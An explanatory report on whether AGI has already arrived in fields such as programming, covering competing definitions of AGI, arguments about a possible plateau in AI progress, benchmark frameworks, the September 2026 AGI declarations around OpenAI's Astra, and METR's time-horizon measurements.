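# Is AGI already here in some fields, and what if AI progress levels off?

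## What the view says and who holds it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches human ability across a wide range of mental work, though researchers have no agreed test for it. Some executives and investors in the AI industry say AGI has in a sense already arrived in certain fields, above all programming, because AI works at the level of skilled people there. People often picture AGI instead as a single future event, when one system can do almost anything a person can do at a desk. Some who hold the first view add that progress may level off, and that a halt would matter less than it seems because companies barely use the models they already have.

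Daniela Amodei, president and co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, touched on every part of this view in a CNBC interview on 3 January 2026. She said AGI was a useful idea many years ago for asking when AI would be as capable as a human, but "by some definitions of that, we've already surpassed that". Her example was Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models that write text and computer code. According to Tech Newsday's *The AGI concept is already outdated, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026), she said Claude programs about as well as many of Anthropic's engineers, but stressed that it still cannot do many things that people can. Because of this mismatch, she called the whole concept "wrong or maybe not wrong, but just outdated".

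Tech Newsday reported that Anthropic's engineers were using Claude for roughly 60 per cent of their work, with a productivity gain of 50 per cent. These are the company's figures about its own product, and they describe people working with Claude, which is a weaker claim than Claude replacing them.

Amodei quoted a saying of her colleagues about the future: "The exponential continues until it doesn't." The Decoder's *Anthropic President Daniela Amodei says "the exponential continues until it doesn't"* reports that the team had believed every year that the pace could not keep up, but it always had. Her point was that this record guarantees nothing and that Anthropic could be wrong to expect more of the same. She did not predict a plateau, that is, a lasting slowdown or halt in the growth of AI ability.

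She was more doubtful about business. Even if the models keep improving, companies may be slow to adopt them for "human reasons": reorganising work takes time, purchasing departments move slowly, and often nobody is sure what to use a model for. Whether AI is a financial bubble then depends on whether the economy can absorb the technology as fast as it advances. Anthropic has a stake in that question. In the same interview, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Criticizes Overspending by Rivals*, Amodei described the company's policy of trying to "do more with less" than its competitors.

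### Models, agents and uneven ability

Claude is a large language model, a program trained to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The science writer George Musser explains that a program must learn grammar and a good deal about the world to do this well (Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*). People can therefore ask such a model almost anything. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time.

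Developers usually add a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training process adjusts it towards whatever earned a high score. This works best on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check quickly. The standard example is writing a program that must pass a set of tests.

An agent is a model that takes many steps by itself with tools such as a browser or a code editor. A plain chatbot answers and waits, while an agent can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, for hours if necessary. Platformer's *Replit's CEO on building a company that can run itself* describes a commercial agent that designs, writes, tests and hosts a finished application after the customer types a sentence. At Replit, which sells this agent, an employee who sees a bug report can tag an agent in the office chat, and the agent proposes a code change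 to fix the bug.

People discuss AGI field by field because the abilities of these systems are uneven, which is commonly called jaggedness. Current models exceed most people in mathematics and factual recall but trail even average people at learning from experience, keeping long-term memories and understanding social situations, according to Google DeepMind research summarised by the journalist Jeremy Kahn (Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*).

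### Masad's "functional AGI"

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, gave a more detailed version of the view in October 2025 on the podcast of the venture capital firm a16z. He said the industry could reach "functional AGI", by which he meant AI that needs only the capacity to learn from real-world data and complete verifiable tasks on its own, not human-like consciousness or reasoning. Business Insider's *The economy doesn't need true AGI, says Replit CEO* (2025) reports his view that developers would take on one sector of the economy after another and "automate a big part of labour that way".

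Replit's CEO, Amjad Masad, gives the reasoning behind this most clearly in an interview with the investor David Cahn (Sequoia Capital's *Replit CEO Amjad Masad on 1 Billion Developers*). Masad expects AI to become very good at tasks that are abundant in the training data and tasks that provide a good environment for reinforcement learning. Games provide one because a program can play against itself. Code does too, because a computer can run it, as does mathematics written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Many office jobs also have some ground truth to train on, and a system trained that way could do them.

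He calls the result "functional" because he does not think it is general. He doubts that such a system would learn efficiently how to succeed in a wholly unfamiliar setting without explicit feedback, and he expects really new ideas to keep coming from people. The published notes to the October podcast (a16z's *Marc Andreessen and Amjad Masad* (2025)) say that GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, improved where answers can be checked but advanced little elsewhere. On this account, AI's progress on a problem depends more on how concrete the problem is than on how difficult it is.

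Masad also worried that the industry was in a "local maximum trap". A local maximum is like a hilltop that is not the highest in the range. A climber who only steps uphill gets stuck there, because reaching a higher peak means going down first. He argued that AI companies earn so much from small improvements to today's large models that they may never do the research needed for a true breakthrough. For that reason he was "bearish" on such a breakthrough and thought the general problem might not be solved "within our lifetimes", though he added "Who knows?"

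This argument is about incentives, but Business Insider points out in the same article that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft have all put their top researchers on AGI, so money has hardly made the labs abandon that goal. Masad could answer that they are all refining the same methods. The dispute can't be settled yet because nobody knows whether more capable AI is possible that those methods cannot produce.

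By April 2026 he had gone further and, in 20VC's *Replit CEO on Why Coding Models Are Plateauing* (2026), applied the idea of a plateau to programming, the field where his own theory predicts the fastest gains. The context was commercial because, according to the summary in Podcast Digest's *Replit CEO*, once the best models stop pulling ahead, a company like Replit can focus on cost and train cheaper models for particular jobs. His practical experience that year seems to conflict with this view. A few months later he told Platformer that agents could now maintain software, not just build the first version, and that a year earlier he would have given a more mixed answer. Perhaps the tools around the models had improved more than the models. But OpenAI also released a new model, Astra, in September 2026, which his April judgement could not have taken into account.

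### Three claims, and how they bear on each other

The view combines three claims that need different evidence:

- Claim A, the domain claim: AI already does the work of at least one field, such as programming, about as well as skilled people.
- Claim B, the plateau claim: the growth of AI ability may slow down for a long time, or stop.
- Claim C, the deployment claim: the models that exist today would still yield large returns if nobody ever built a better one, because people use them for so little of what they can do. That gap between ability and use has a name, the capability overhang.

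Few people hold all three claims at full strength. Amodei asserts the domain claim, leaves open the possibility of a plateau, and says only that deployment trails ability. In 2025, Masad described functional AGI as within reach but not yet here. By mid-2026 he was telling Platformer that most engineers no longer look at the code, and that Replit's own engineers look at it only just before it goes into use. His version of the deployment claim also requires more than today's models. He thinks existing methods are good enough, but automating the economy sector by sector means using them to train new models on each sector's data. A freeze on methods would therefore leave far more room for gains than a freeze on models.

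Chris Pedregal of the software company Granola makes a purer form of the deployment claim. He told the same publication's podcast that we are only 5 percent into the AI transformation of work. The figure is an impression with no stated unit, and it leaves open how much of the other 95 percent would need better models. Masad has since put a date on his own expectation, predicting in an October 2026 post that by the end of 2030 every company in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American firms, will be one in which people set the goals and agents carry out the work (Masad (2026), in *The Rise of the Self-Driving Company*). His evidence is Replit itself. He writes that its engineers' code output grew almost threefold between January and June 2026, while reviews took no longer and the company did not have to undo more changes or deal with more faults in its product. That is a real result,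 but a software firm that makes agents is about the most favourable case one could choose, and the post announces a product for other businesses. More code is also not the same as more value, as Masad conceded to Platformer.

The deployment claim can be true with or without a plateau. If models keep improving, companies will still profit from the ones they have, though after a year or two it would be hard to say how much of that profit the older models could have earned alone. The claim would matter more in a plateau, because existing models would then be the only source of gains.

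The domain claim gives the deployment claim some support but doesn't prove it. An employer who can buy programming at the level of a skilled engineer has good reason to expect savings, but the result depends on the price, the purchasing department, and how much of the company's work was programming. The deployment claim could also be true without the domain claim, because a model that falls well short of a skilled worker can still save that worker hours every week. Anthropic reports this kind of gain in its internal figures.

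The claim that AGI is already here in some fields implies nothing about whether AI progress will level off. In Musser's article, Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, says, "The human level is an arbitrary point." Chess programs, for example, kept improving after they reached it.

Some well-known sceptics expect limits but do not accept that AGI has arrived in any field. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and author, wrote in August 2025 that nobody with intellectual integrity should still believe that "pure scaling" will lead to AGI. Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought AGI might be "decades" away. R&D World reports that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has since come to agree with Marcus about language models. Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" had become a standard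 argument for relying on computing power. These critics dispute that larger language models will become generally intelligent. That is a narrower claim than a forecast that AI will stop improving, so a model could keep getting better at programming for years without proving them wrong.

### The rival picture

Others expect AI's ability to keep rising in every field until one system can do everything. Daniela Amodei's brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, is among the best-known advocates of this view. In February 2026 he said that "we are near the end of the exponential". SmarterX's *Anthropic's CEO Says We're Near "the End of the Exponential"* explains that he meant systems that outperform any human at any cognitive task were approaching, leaving tests pegged to human ability with nothing to measure, not that progress was levelling off. The host of a World Economic Forum podcast with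 Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, used "AGI" in the same sense, for AI "smarter than humans at just about everything". Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, makes a more modest prediction. In a debate with Masad (a16z's *Amjad Masad & Adam D'Angelo*), he said remote work would be automated in about five years, while Masad maintained that the industry was "brute-forcing intelligence" without understanding it.

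On this picture, jaggedness is a passing stage, and so is any period in which AI matches people in programming but not in much else. People who hold this view can still be cautious about spending. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei has kept Anthropic's spending below that of its largest rivals because, he told an interviewer, even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company. He and his sister, Daniela Amodei, differ less than the two pictures do, since both run a company whose plans assume continued progress. Her caution is about how sure anyone can be of that progress.

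### Where the term AGI came from

Daniela Amodei says that AI has passed human level "by some definitions", and those definitions have changed over nearly thirty years. Mark Gubrud, a graduate student at the University of Maryland, coined "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in a paper for a nanotechnology conference. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in essentially any operation. Kahn, whose article traces the term's history, writes that hardly anyone noticed the paper.

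The term caught on after Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, reinvented it in the early 2000s. He was helping Goertzel and others with a book, and they wanted a name that would distinguish their goal from the machine learning of the day, in which each program learned one narrow task. Goertzel had considered "real AI" and "strong AI". The field was coming out of a lean period in which, he recalls, anyone who talked about building thinking machines was likely to be considered "a nutcase". Goertzel's definition required a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts and to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was built.

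Companies then adopted the term. DeepMind put it on the front page of its first business plan in 2010, and OpenAI made AGI its mission in 2015. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on paid work rather than learning, so Masad's functional AGI could meet it if enough sectors were automated. It would fail Goertzel's definition because it cannot learn its way through an unfamiliar situation. A later contract between OpenAI and Microsoft went further, reportedly equating AGI with technology able to generate at least $100 billion in profits.

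In popular use, the meaning of AGI has shifted towards superintelligence, or AI far beyond any human. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, objects that this confuses two separate scales, how general a system is and how good it is. Musser writes that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Agüera y Arcas therefore thinks AGI arrived years ago, with language models.

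On the two scales, "AGI in some fields" describes how good a fairly general system has become in one part of its range. The model that writes code can also draft a contract or discuss a poem, though less reliably. Without that breadth the phrase would be odd, because a system that excelled in one field alone would be a narrow tool, like a calculator.

Public declarations that AGI is here or nearly here became more common during 2026. OpenAI made one in September when it released Astra. In March, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said "I think we've achieved AGI". His interviewer had proposed a test for AGI, which was whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Later in the conversation, Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

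## How the definition of AGI decides whether it has arrived

Two people can agree about everything a model does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. They each have to decide which tasks count, which people to compare the AI with, and how to combine strong and weak results into one answer. Most public declarations leave at least one of these choices unstated.

An invented example shows how much the answer depends on the definition of AGI. Suppose testers score a model in ten fields of office work, where 100 is the performance of a typical skilled person in each field.

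| Field | Invented score |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 160 |
| Translation | 150 |
| Programming | 140 |
| Factual research | 130 |
| Data analysis | 120 |
| Legal drafting | 105 |
| Bookkeeping | 85 |
| Graphic design | 70 |
| Teaching | 60 |
| Running a month-long project | 20 |

The model's average score is 104, so AGI has arrived if the definition relies on the average. If the definition counts the fields in which the model reaches 100, AGI has partly arrived, because the model does so in six out of ten. If a general intelligence can't have a severe weakness, AGI hasn't arrived, because the model scores 20 for running a long project.

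The average exceeds 100 only because the model's surplus in mathematics offsets its failure in project management. If the testers cap each score at 100, since extra mathematical talent doesn't get a project finished, the average drops to 83.5. The result also depends on the comparison group. If typical adults do half as well as skilled people in every field, the model's scores double when measured against typical adults, and it passes nine fields instead of six. If the testers leave out the four fields the model originally failed, perhaps because those are the hardest to test, the model qualifies as AGI even under the weakest-field rule. Real test designers are tempted to leave out such fields, because verifiable tasks are the easiest to score, and reinforcement learning also works best on those tasks.

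### Scales and scores

In 2023, Shane Legg and other Google DeepMind researchers published "Levels of AGI", a framework that rates AI on the same two scales Agüera y Arcas distinguishes, which it calls breadth and depth. The writer Benjamin Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?* that the framework compares AI with people who are skilled at the task. An AI is "competent AGI" if it matches the median skilled person over a wide range of non-physical tasks, which must include planning and self-evaluation, and "expert AGI" if it reaches the 90th percentile.

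The DeepMind researchers rated language models "emerging AGI", below competent, and Todd reports that they kept this rating in a 2025 update. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises their rating as "Competent" narrow AI. Both can be true because a model can match skilled people on a limited set of tasks while trailing them over the full range, which is roughly what the domain claim describes.

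Todd prefers skilled people as the standard because employers hire specialists, not people picked at random. When Claude Opus 4.6 was current, he concluded that AI was not yet AGI because it was still worse than almost anyone at managing a project for more than a couple of days, or at running a vending machine while somebody tried to scam it. Later models may have closed some of those gaps.

A "wide range" of tasks is vague, so *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists ten specific abilities to test. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the versatility and proficiency of its thinking. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. Some test questions are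 very easy for people, such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
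| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models in August 2026, so the 57 describes a model from the previous year. The table does not include programming. The researchers wanted to measure basic mental abilities and deliberately left out specialised know-how that earns money, so a model could take over most of a software team's work and gain few points. *A Definition of AGI* therefore can't confirm or refute the domain claim. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, points out that this one does not state whether good answers to a tester's prompts are enough or whether the AI must also act on its own.

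Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on their own total. A system could score 90 and still have no long-term memory storage, and it would then suffer from a kind of amnesia. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, turned this worry into arithmetic by replacing the plain average with a generalised mean:

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p sets how much high scores can make up for low ones. At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, and as p falls towards minus infinity it gives the lowest score. GPT-5 gets 58 per cent at p = 1 (Fourati used a slightly different version of the scores), 16 per cent at p = 0 and 0 per cent at p = −1. Fourati's preferred measure averages the results for all values of p between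 −1 and 1, which gives GPT-5 24 per cent.

The 16 per cent depends heavily on how Fourati handled GPT-5's zero for memory storage. Any geometric mean that includes a zero is itself zero, so he replaced it with a tiny positive value. A replacement of 1 per cent would have given about 39. Fourati's simulation of improved memory gives a more solid result. Raising only GPT-5's memory storage, from 0 to 30 per cent, adds three points to the ordinary average but lifts the geometric mean to about 55. Whether such a model is slightly or vastly closer to AGI depends on how much one thinks the other nine abilities need memory.

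In March 2026, DeepMind researchers, again including Legg, also switched to a list of ten faculties. Fortune reports that their newer framework compares AI with people on each one, including perception, attention, learning and social cognition.

### Definitions for people who want work done

Sequoia Capital's essay *2026*, published early that year, defines AGI as "the ability to figure things out". On this view, an AI can figure things out if it has background knowledge, can reason with it, and can keep trying until it reaches an answer. The essay calls agents that work for long stretches "functionally AGI" and names coding agents as the first example.

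The essay's main example is a founder who asks an agent to recruit someone to handle relations with software developers. The agent finds job titles uninformative, so it looks at conference talks instead, checks which speakers have a real following online, and rules out one who has just changed jobs. After 31 minutes it has one candidate and a draft email. The essay gives no success rate for such searches, and it acknowledges that agents hallucinate, lose context and sometimes confidently pursue the wrong approach. It estimates that they work reliably for only about 30 minutes.

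Sequoia's test for AGI is whether a customer can "hire" the AI, and the essay lists products that supposedly do the work of a law firm associate, a medical specialist, a security tester and a mathematician. The standard is a competent employee, but nobody measures whether the products meet it. The test also has no rule for combining fields, because a customer hires an agent for one job at a time. Under this test, AGI almost inevitably counts as having arrived in some field.

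OpenAI's charter also defines AGI by work but sets a much higher bar, requiring AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Todd takes this to mean that employers would rather hire the AI for almost any job, which is plainly not the case. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age that the value of work depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. A change in the labour market could therefore move the threshold for AGI without any change in AI.

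Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School proposed the label "Jagged AGI" as a compromise in April 2025. He meant models that outperform people in enough areas to change how we work but are unreliable in others, so people still need expertise to know where to trust them. Because the label describes this unevenness instead of giving a single yes or no, it is more accurate than simply saying "AGI has arrived", but it is also hard to prove wrong.

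### The argument that language models already qualify

The most discussed academic case for a plain "yes" appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields run from philosophy to machine learning, argued in a commentary that current language models already have general intelligence. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego and the philosophy site Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* both summarise the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

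1. General intelligence means enough breadth and depth of mental ability, and human beings are the clear cases that show how much is enough.
2. A generally intelligent system need not be perfect or master every field, since no individual person does. It also need not work like a human brain or surpass humanity.
3. People judge each other's intelligence from conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head, and should judge machines in the same way.
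4. Current language models supply that evidence, so by reasonable standards they have general intelligence.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for the last premise into tiers. The lowest is the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages and tries to tell a machine from a person. Researchers in San Diego found in March 2025 that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they picked the actual people. The expert tier includes gold-medal results at science olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several subjects. Chen and colleagues say frontier models have reached both tiers. They don't require a third, superhuman tier of revolutionary discoveries, because hardly any people would pass it.

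The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, attacks the definition in the first premise. He argues that it is circular if "cognitive" tasks are just those that need intelligence. He also finds it too broad to separate intelligence from imitation. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to prove that his find isn't pyrite. The charge of circularity is weaker than it looks, because the commentary names the abilities it means: mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. But whether AI meets the definition then depends largely on which abilities are listed, and the list leaves out learning on the job.

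Another philosopher, Daniel Story, pointed out on Daily Nous that the commentary begins with tasks humans can do and later dismisses the demand for a body as a bias towards humans. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises the question itself, arguing that human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, so the answer is yes in one sense and no in another. The post also objects that the commentary shifts from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term many people use for something close to superintelligence.

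The exemptions in the second premise are mostly fair. Nobody demands that a person know every subject, and Chen and colleagues are right that many critics hold AI to a standard no human meets. Learning is harder to exempt, because a person who can't do bookkeeping can usually pick it up and still know it next month, whereas GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Chen and colleagues answer a related objection, that models need far more examples than children do, by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year. That is a reasonable reply about how a skill was acquired, but it doesn't address a model's failure to retain anything from the work it does after training.

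Autonomy raises a similar difficulty. Chen and colleagues concede that today's models don't form their own goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent while answering only when asked. Will Conner replied on Daily Nous that general intelligence plausibly includes setting new goals when circumstances change, and that their commentary gives little argument against this. The disagreement matters more for jobs than for the word "intelligence", because an employer can use a model that doesn't set its own goals but still needs someone to keep asking it the right questions.

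The third premise draws the deepest objections. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, pointed out that a look-up table could in principle hold a good reply to every possible message. It would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. He thinks behaviour is good evidence of intelligence in a person, because we know a human brain produced it, but weaker evidence in a machine built to produce it. In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) adds that engineers know how language models work. The models use statistics to predict the next piece of text, and he says this explains their behaviour without any appeal to understanding.

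Vannacci's argument is too broad, because it would also imply that people aren't intelligent if neuroscience fully explained the brain. He wants evidence that a system's known mechanism can't fully explain its behaviour, and no machine could provide that if engineers understood it completely. Bergen also denies that the explanation is complete, saying in Erika Johnson's article that researchers have built very capable models without knowing why their methods worked.

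Maudlin's point holds for what intelligence is, but it has less force against claims about work. If a model writes a sound program, the customer has the program whether or not the model understood anything. Masad's "functional" AGI rests on this distinction. The commentary's case is therefore strongest for the modest conclusion that models have wide and often expert ability, and weakest if "human-level" means that they could replace a person in any job.

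### Whether one field can be enough

Chen and colleagues class chess programs as narrow, however well they play. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and nobody called that AGI in chess. If generality is what separates AGI from other AI, then AGI in one field seems like a contradiction.

The usual reply is that "general" describes the model, which companies also use for law and customer service, rather than the field. Programming is also broader than chess. A chess position contains everything a player needs, but a programmer has to work out what a client wants, read other people's documentation, and notice when a request makes no sense. Skill at the whole job would be better evidence of general ability than skill at any board game, though a high score on short coding exercises would not.

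This reply works less well for some of Sequoia's examples. The lawyer, security tester and recruiter are separate products, each with tools and checks built for one trade. If most of their skill comes from the model, they share a general ability. They look more like a collection of narrow programs, such as chess engines, if most of it comes from the surrounding software. In practice the skill comes from both, in proportions that vary by product.

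The phrase "AGI in some fields" doesn't contradict itself if it describes a general system, but it can lead people to think it claims more than that. In DeepMind's terms, such a system would be "competent" over a narrow range of tasks but only "emerging" as AGI.

### Generality as the wrong goal

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and two colleagues, including Yann LeCun, propose dropping the "G" from AGI. They argue that human intelligence isn't general. Evolution made people good at what survival required, such as walking and recognising objects, and these abilities feel easy even though engineers struggle to reproduce them. Chess feels hard to people but is easy for computers. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is good only compared with other humans, who are bad at chess.

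The researchers want a definition to be feasible, consistent and measurable, and they find that each popular definition fails at least one of these criteria. In their view, Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is inconsistent because a human range of abilities counts as general under it, and OpenAI's isn't measurable because the list of economically valuable tasks keeps growing. They argue that definitions covering every computable task aren't feasible, citing the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method beats all others when performance is averaged over every possible problem.

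Their replacement, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is AI that can learn to outdo people at any important task they do, and can also take on useful tasks they can't. They measure it by how quickly the AI learns a new task. An AI would not need to be good at everything at once, so uneven abilities would no longer count against it.

Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have objected that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. A brain is general, they say, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

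They are right about the sliver, but it isn't obvious why it matters. Most possible problems are patternless noise that no one would want to solve. The No Free Lunch theorem gives those problems as much weight as real ones. Real problems share a lot of structure, so the theorem doesn't rule out a single system that is good at most things people care about. The proposal also relies on the word "important", and testers would have to decide what is important before they could measure anything. Rebecca Johnson's complaint about OpenAI's definition applies here too.

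Speed of learning is still worth asking about. Masad expects companies to train models for one sector after another. By the standard of Goldfeder and colleagues, the key fact about that plan is how much time, data and human effort each new sector takes, and a high score in programming doesn't measure that.

### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about this time and perhaps to this model. In a separate interview he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days later Jensen Huang, whose company supplied the chips used to train Astra, wrote on X, "AGI has arrived."

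Huang gave no definition of AGI. In March he had accepted a test about building a company worth $1 billion, but Fortune (2026) noted that his September post didn't mention it. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) connects Brockman's remarks with OpenAI's phrase about systems "generally smarter than humans", which doesn't specify which humans or which abilities.

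Both men had money at stake. The Next Web reports that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, and Huang promised in his post that 400,000 more Nvidia chips would come online next. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. These interests don't make their statements false, but they are a reason to ask for evidence.

OpenAI as a company was more careful. It announced test results on its official account without using the term AGI. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay in which he called for extreme caution and said he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had recently said on a podcast that AGI was an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also thought it was "sort of" here, or close.

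A week after the release, the AGI Society, which has its own research conference and journal, compared Astra with the tests for AGI that researchers have proposed over the years. Its paper, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), starts by pointing out that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold. The proposed tests range from Turing's imitation game to Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Many of these tests had never been run on Astra.

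The comparison also covers ten tasks that Gary Marcus drew up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, as the terms of a bet. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to writing a book of Pulitzer Prize quality. Marcus and Brundage would take success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality. The test counts fields passed, like the middle rule in the invented example. But several of its tasks compare AI with the best people alive, so a model could fail the test and still outperform most professionals.

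Astra's results on more conventional tests were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. These percentages can't be used directly in a table like the invented one above, because they give the share of tasks Astra solved but not how a skilled person would have done. Without that comparison, the AutomationBench score could be well below or well above a professional's.

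The AGI Society cautions against crediting Astra alone for OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI announced the solution within days of the declarations. It said that an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proposed proof, and that Astra then helped to formalise and verify it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the AGI Society published its comparison. If it holds, such a discovery belongs in the superhuman tier of the *Nature* commentary, but it would be evidence about OpenAI's systems together, whereas Huang's claim was about one model.

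### Why a perfect score did not settle the matter

Much of the excitement came from ARC-AGI-3, a test made by the ARC Prize foundation. The player enters an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize had checked that people could solve every game, and had tested about 500 members of the public to see how many moves they needed. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that earlier frontier models had scored only about 1 per cent.

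ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the gap between Astra's two scores on the test, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, to the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness also let Astra keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compress long histories.

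In the standard set-up, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed. In the adapted set-up, its lowest score was 96.7 per cent. Memory seems to have limited Astra's scores more than any lack of reasoning, which fits the weakness Hendrycks and colleagues had found in GPT-5. They use the term "capability contortion" for developers' use of a long working memory to make up for missing long-term storage, and warn that it can create an illusion of generality.

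Neither score is clearly the right one. People remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so it doesn't seem unfair to let Astra do the same, and a customer who buys the whole product will care about the score of 99.9. ARC Prize keeps the standard version because it allows a like-for-like comparison between companies, and because ARC Prize believes a future AGI should manage under those conditions.

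With the adapted harness, Astra also used fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* recounts a 2019 argument by François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, that developers can produce skill with enough training data, so a high score need not show intelligence. The result partly answers this objection because Astra had to learn the games as it played.

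ARC Prize still declined to call Astra AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games sample a small part of that. Their rules are fixed, the same move always has the same effect, and each has a definite goal, which is seldom true of a job. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the test measures fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation but leaves out much else. He doubted there would ever be a single test for AGI, and said he would "eat my hat" if nobody found something trivial that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't.

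*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues more generally that higher benchmark scores don't show that a system meets the requirements for general intelligence, because the available benchmarks don't test all of them. This is a sound warning, but critics could repeat it after every success. Forrester, a research and consulting firm, accuses independent experts of doing much the same by moving the definition of AGI towards superintelligence. The accusation doesn't apply to ARC Prize, which said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI.

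Forrester had also defined AGI in advance, in August 2025, by the ability to learn, collaborate and build tools, with a first stage it called "competent". It judged that Astra had reached this stage because Astra wrote its own software tools and corrected itself while playing. Forrester admits that the learning disappears when a session ends and that Astra collaborates poorly over longer periods. The "competent" stage requires only that AI be effective within a specific domain and under close supervision. A system that met only this standard would not be AGI under OpenAI's charter, which reserves the term for "highly autonomous systems".

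## Software: the strongest case for human-level AI in one field

Daniela Amodei, Masad and Sequoia Capital all point to programming when they say that AI works at the level of skilled people, and it is also the field with the best evidence. Researchers have timed professional programmers and AI agents on the same tasks, engineers have described very large programs that agents rewrote under their supervision, and OpenAI has published figures on how often agents finish the work its own researchers give them. The timed tests and the rewrites make the claim of human-level AI in programming look close to proven, but OpenAI's figures make it look premature.

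The timed tests come from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. In March 2025 it introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person to do it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The January 2026 version has 228 tasks, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, and 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. Each task is self-contained and has clear instructions, and a computer can score the result.

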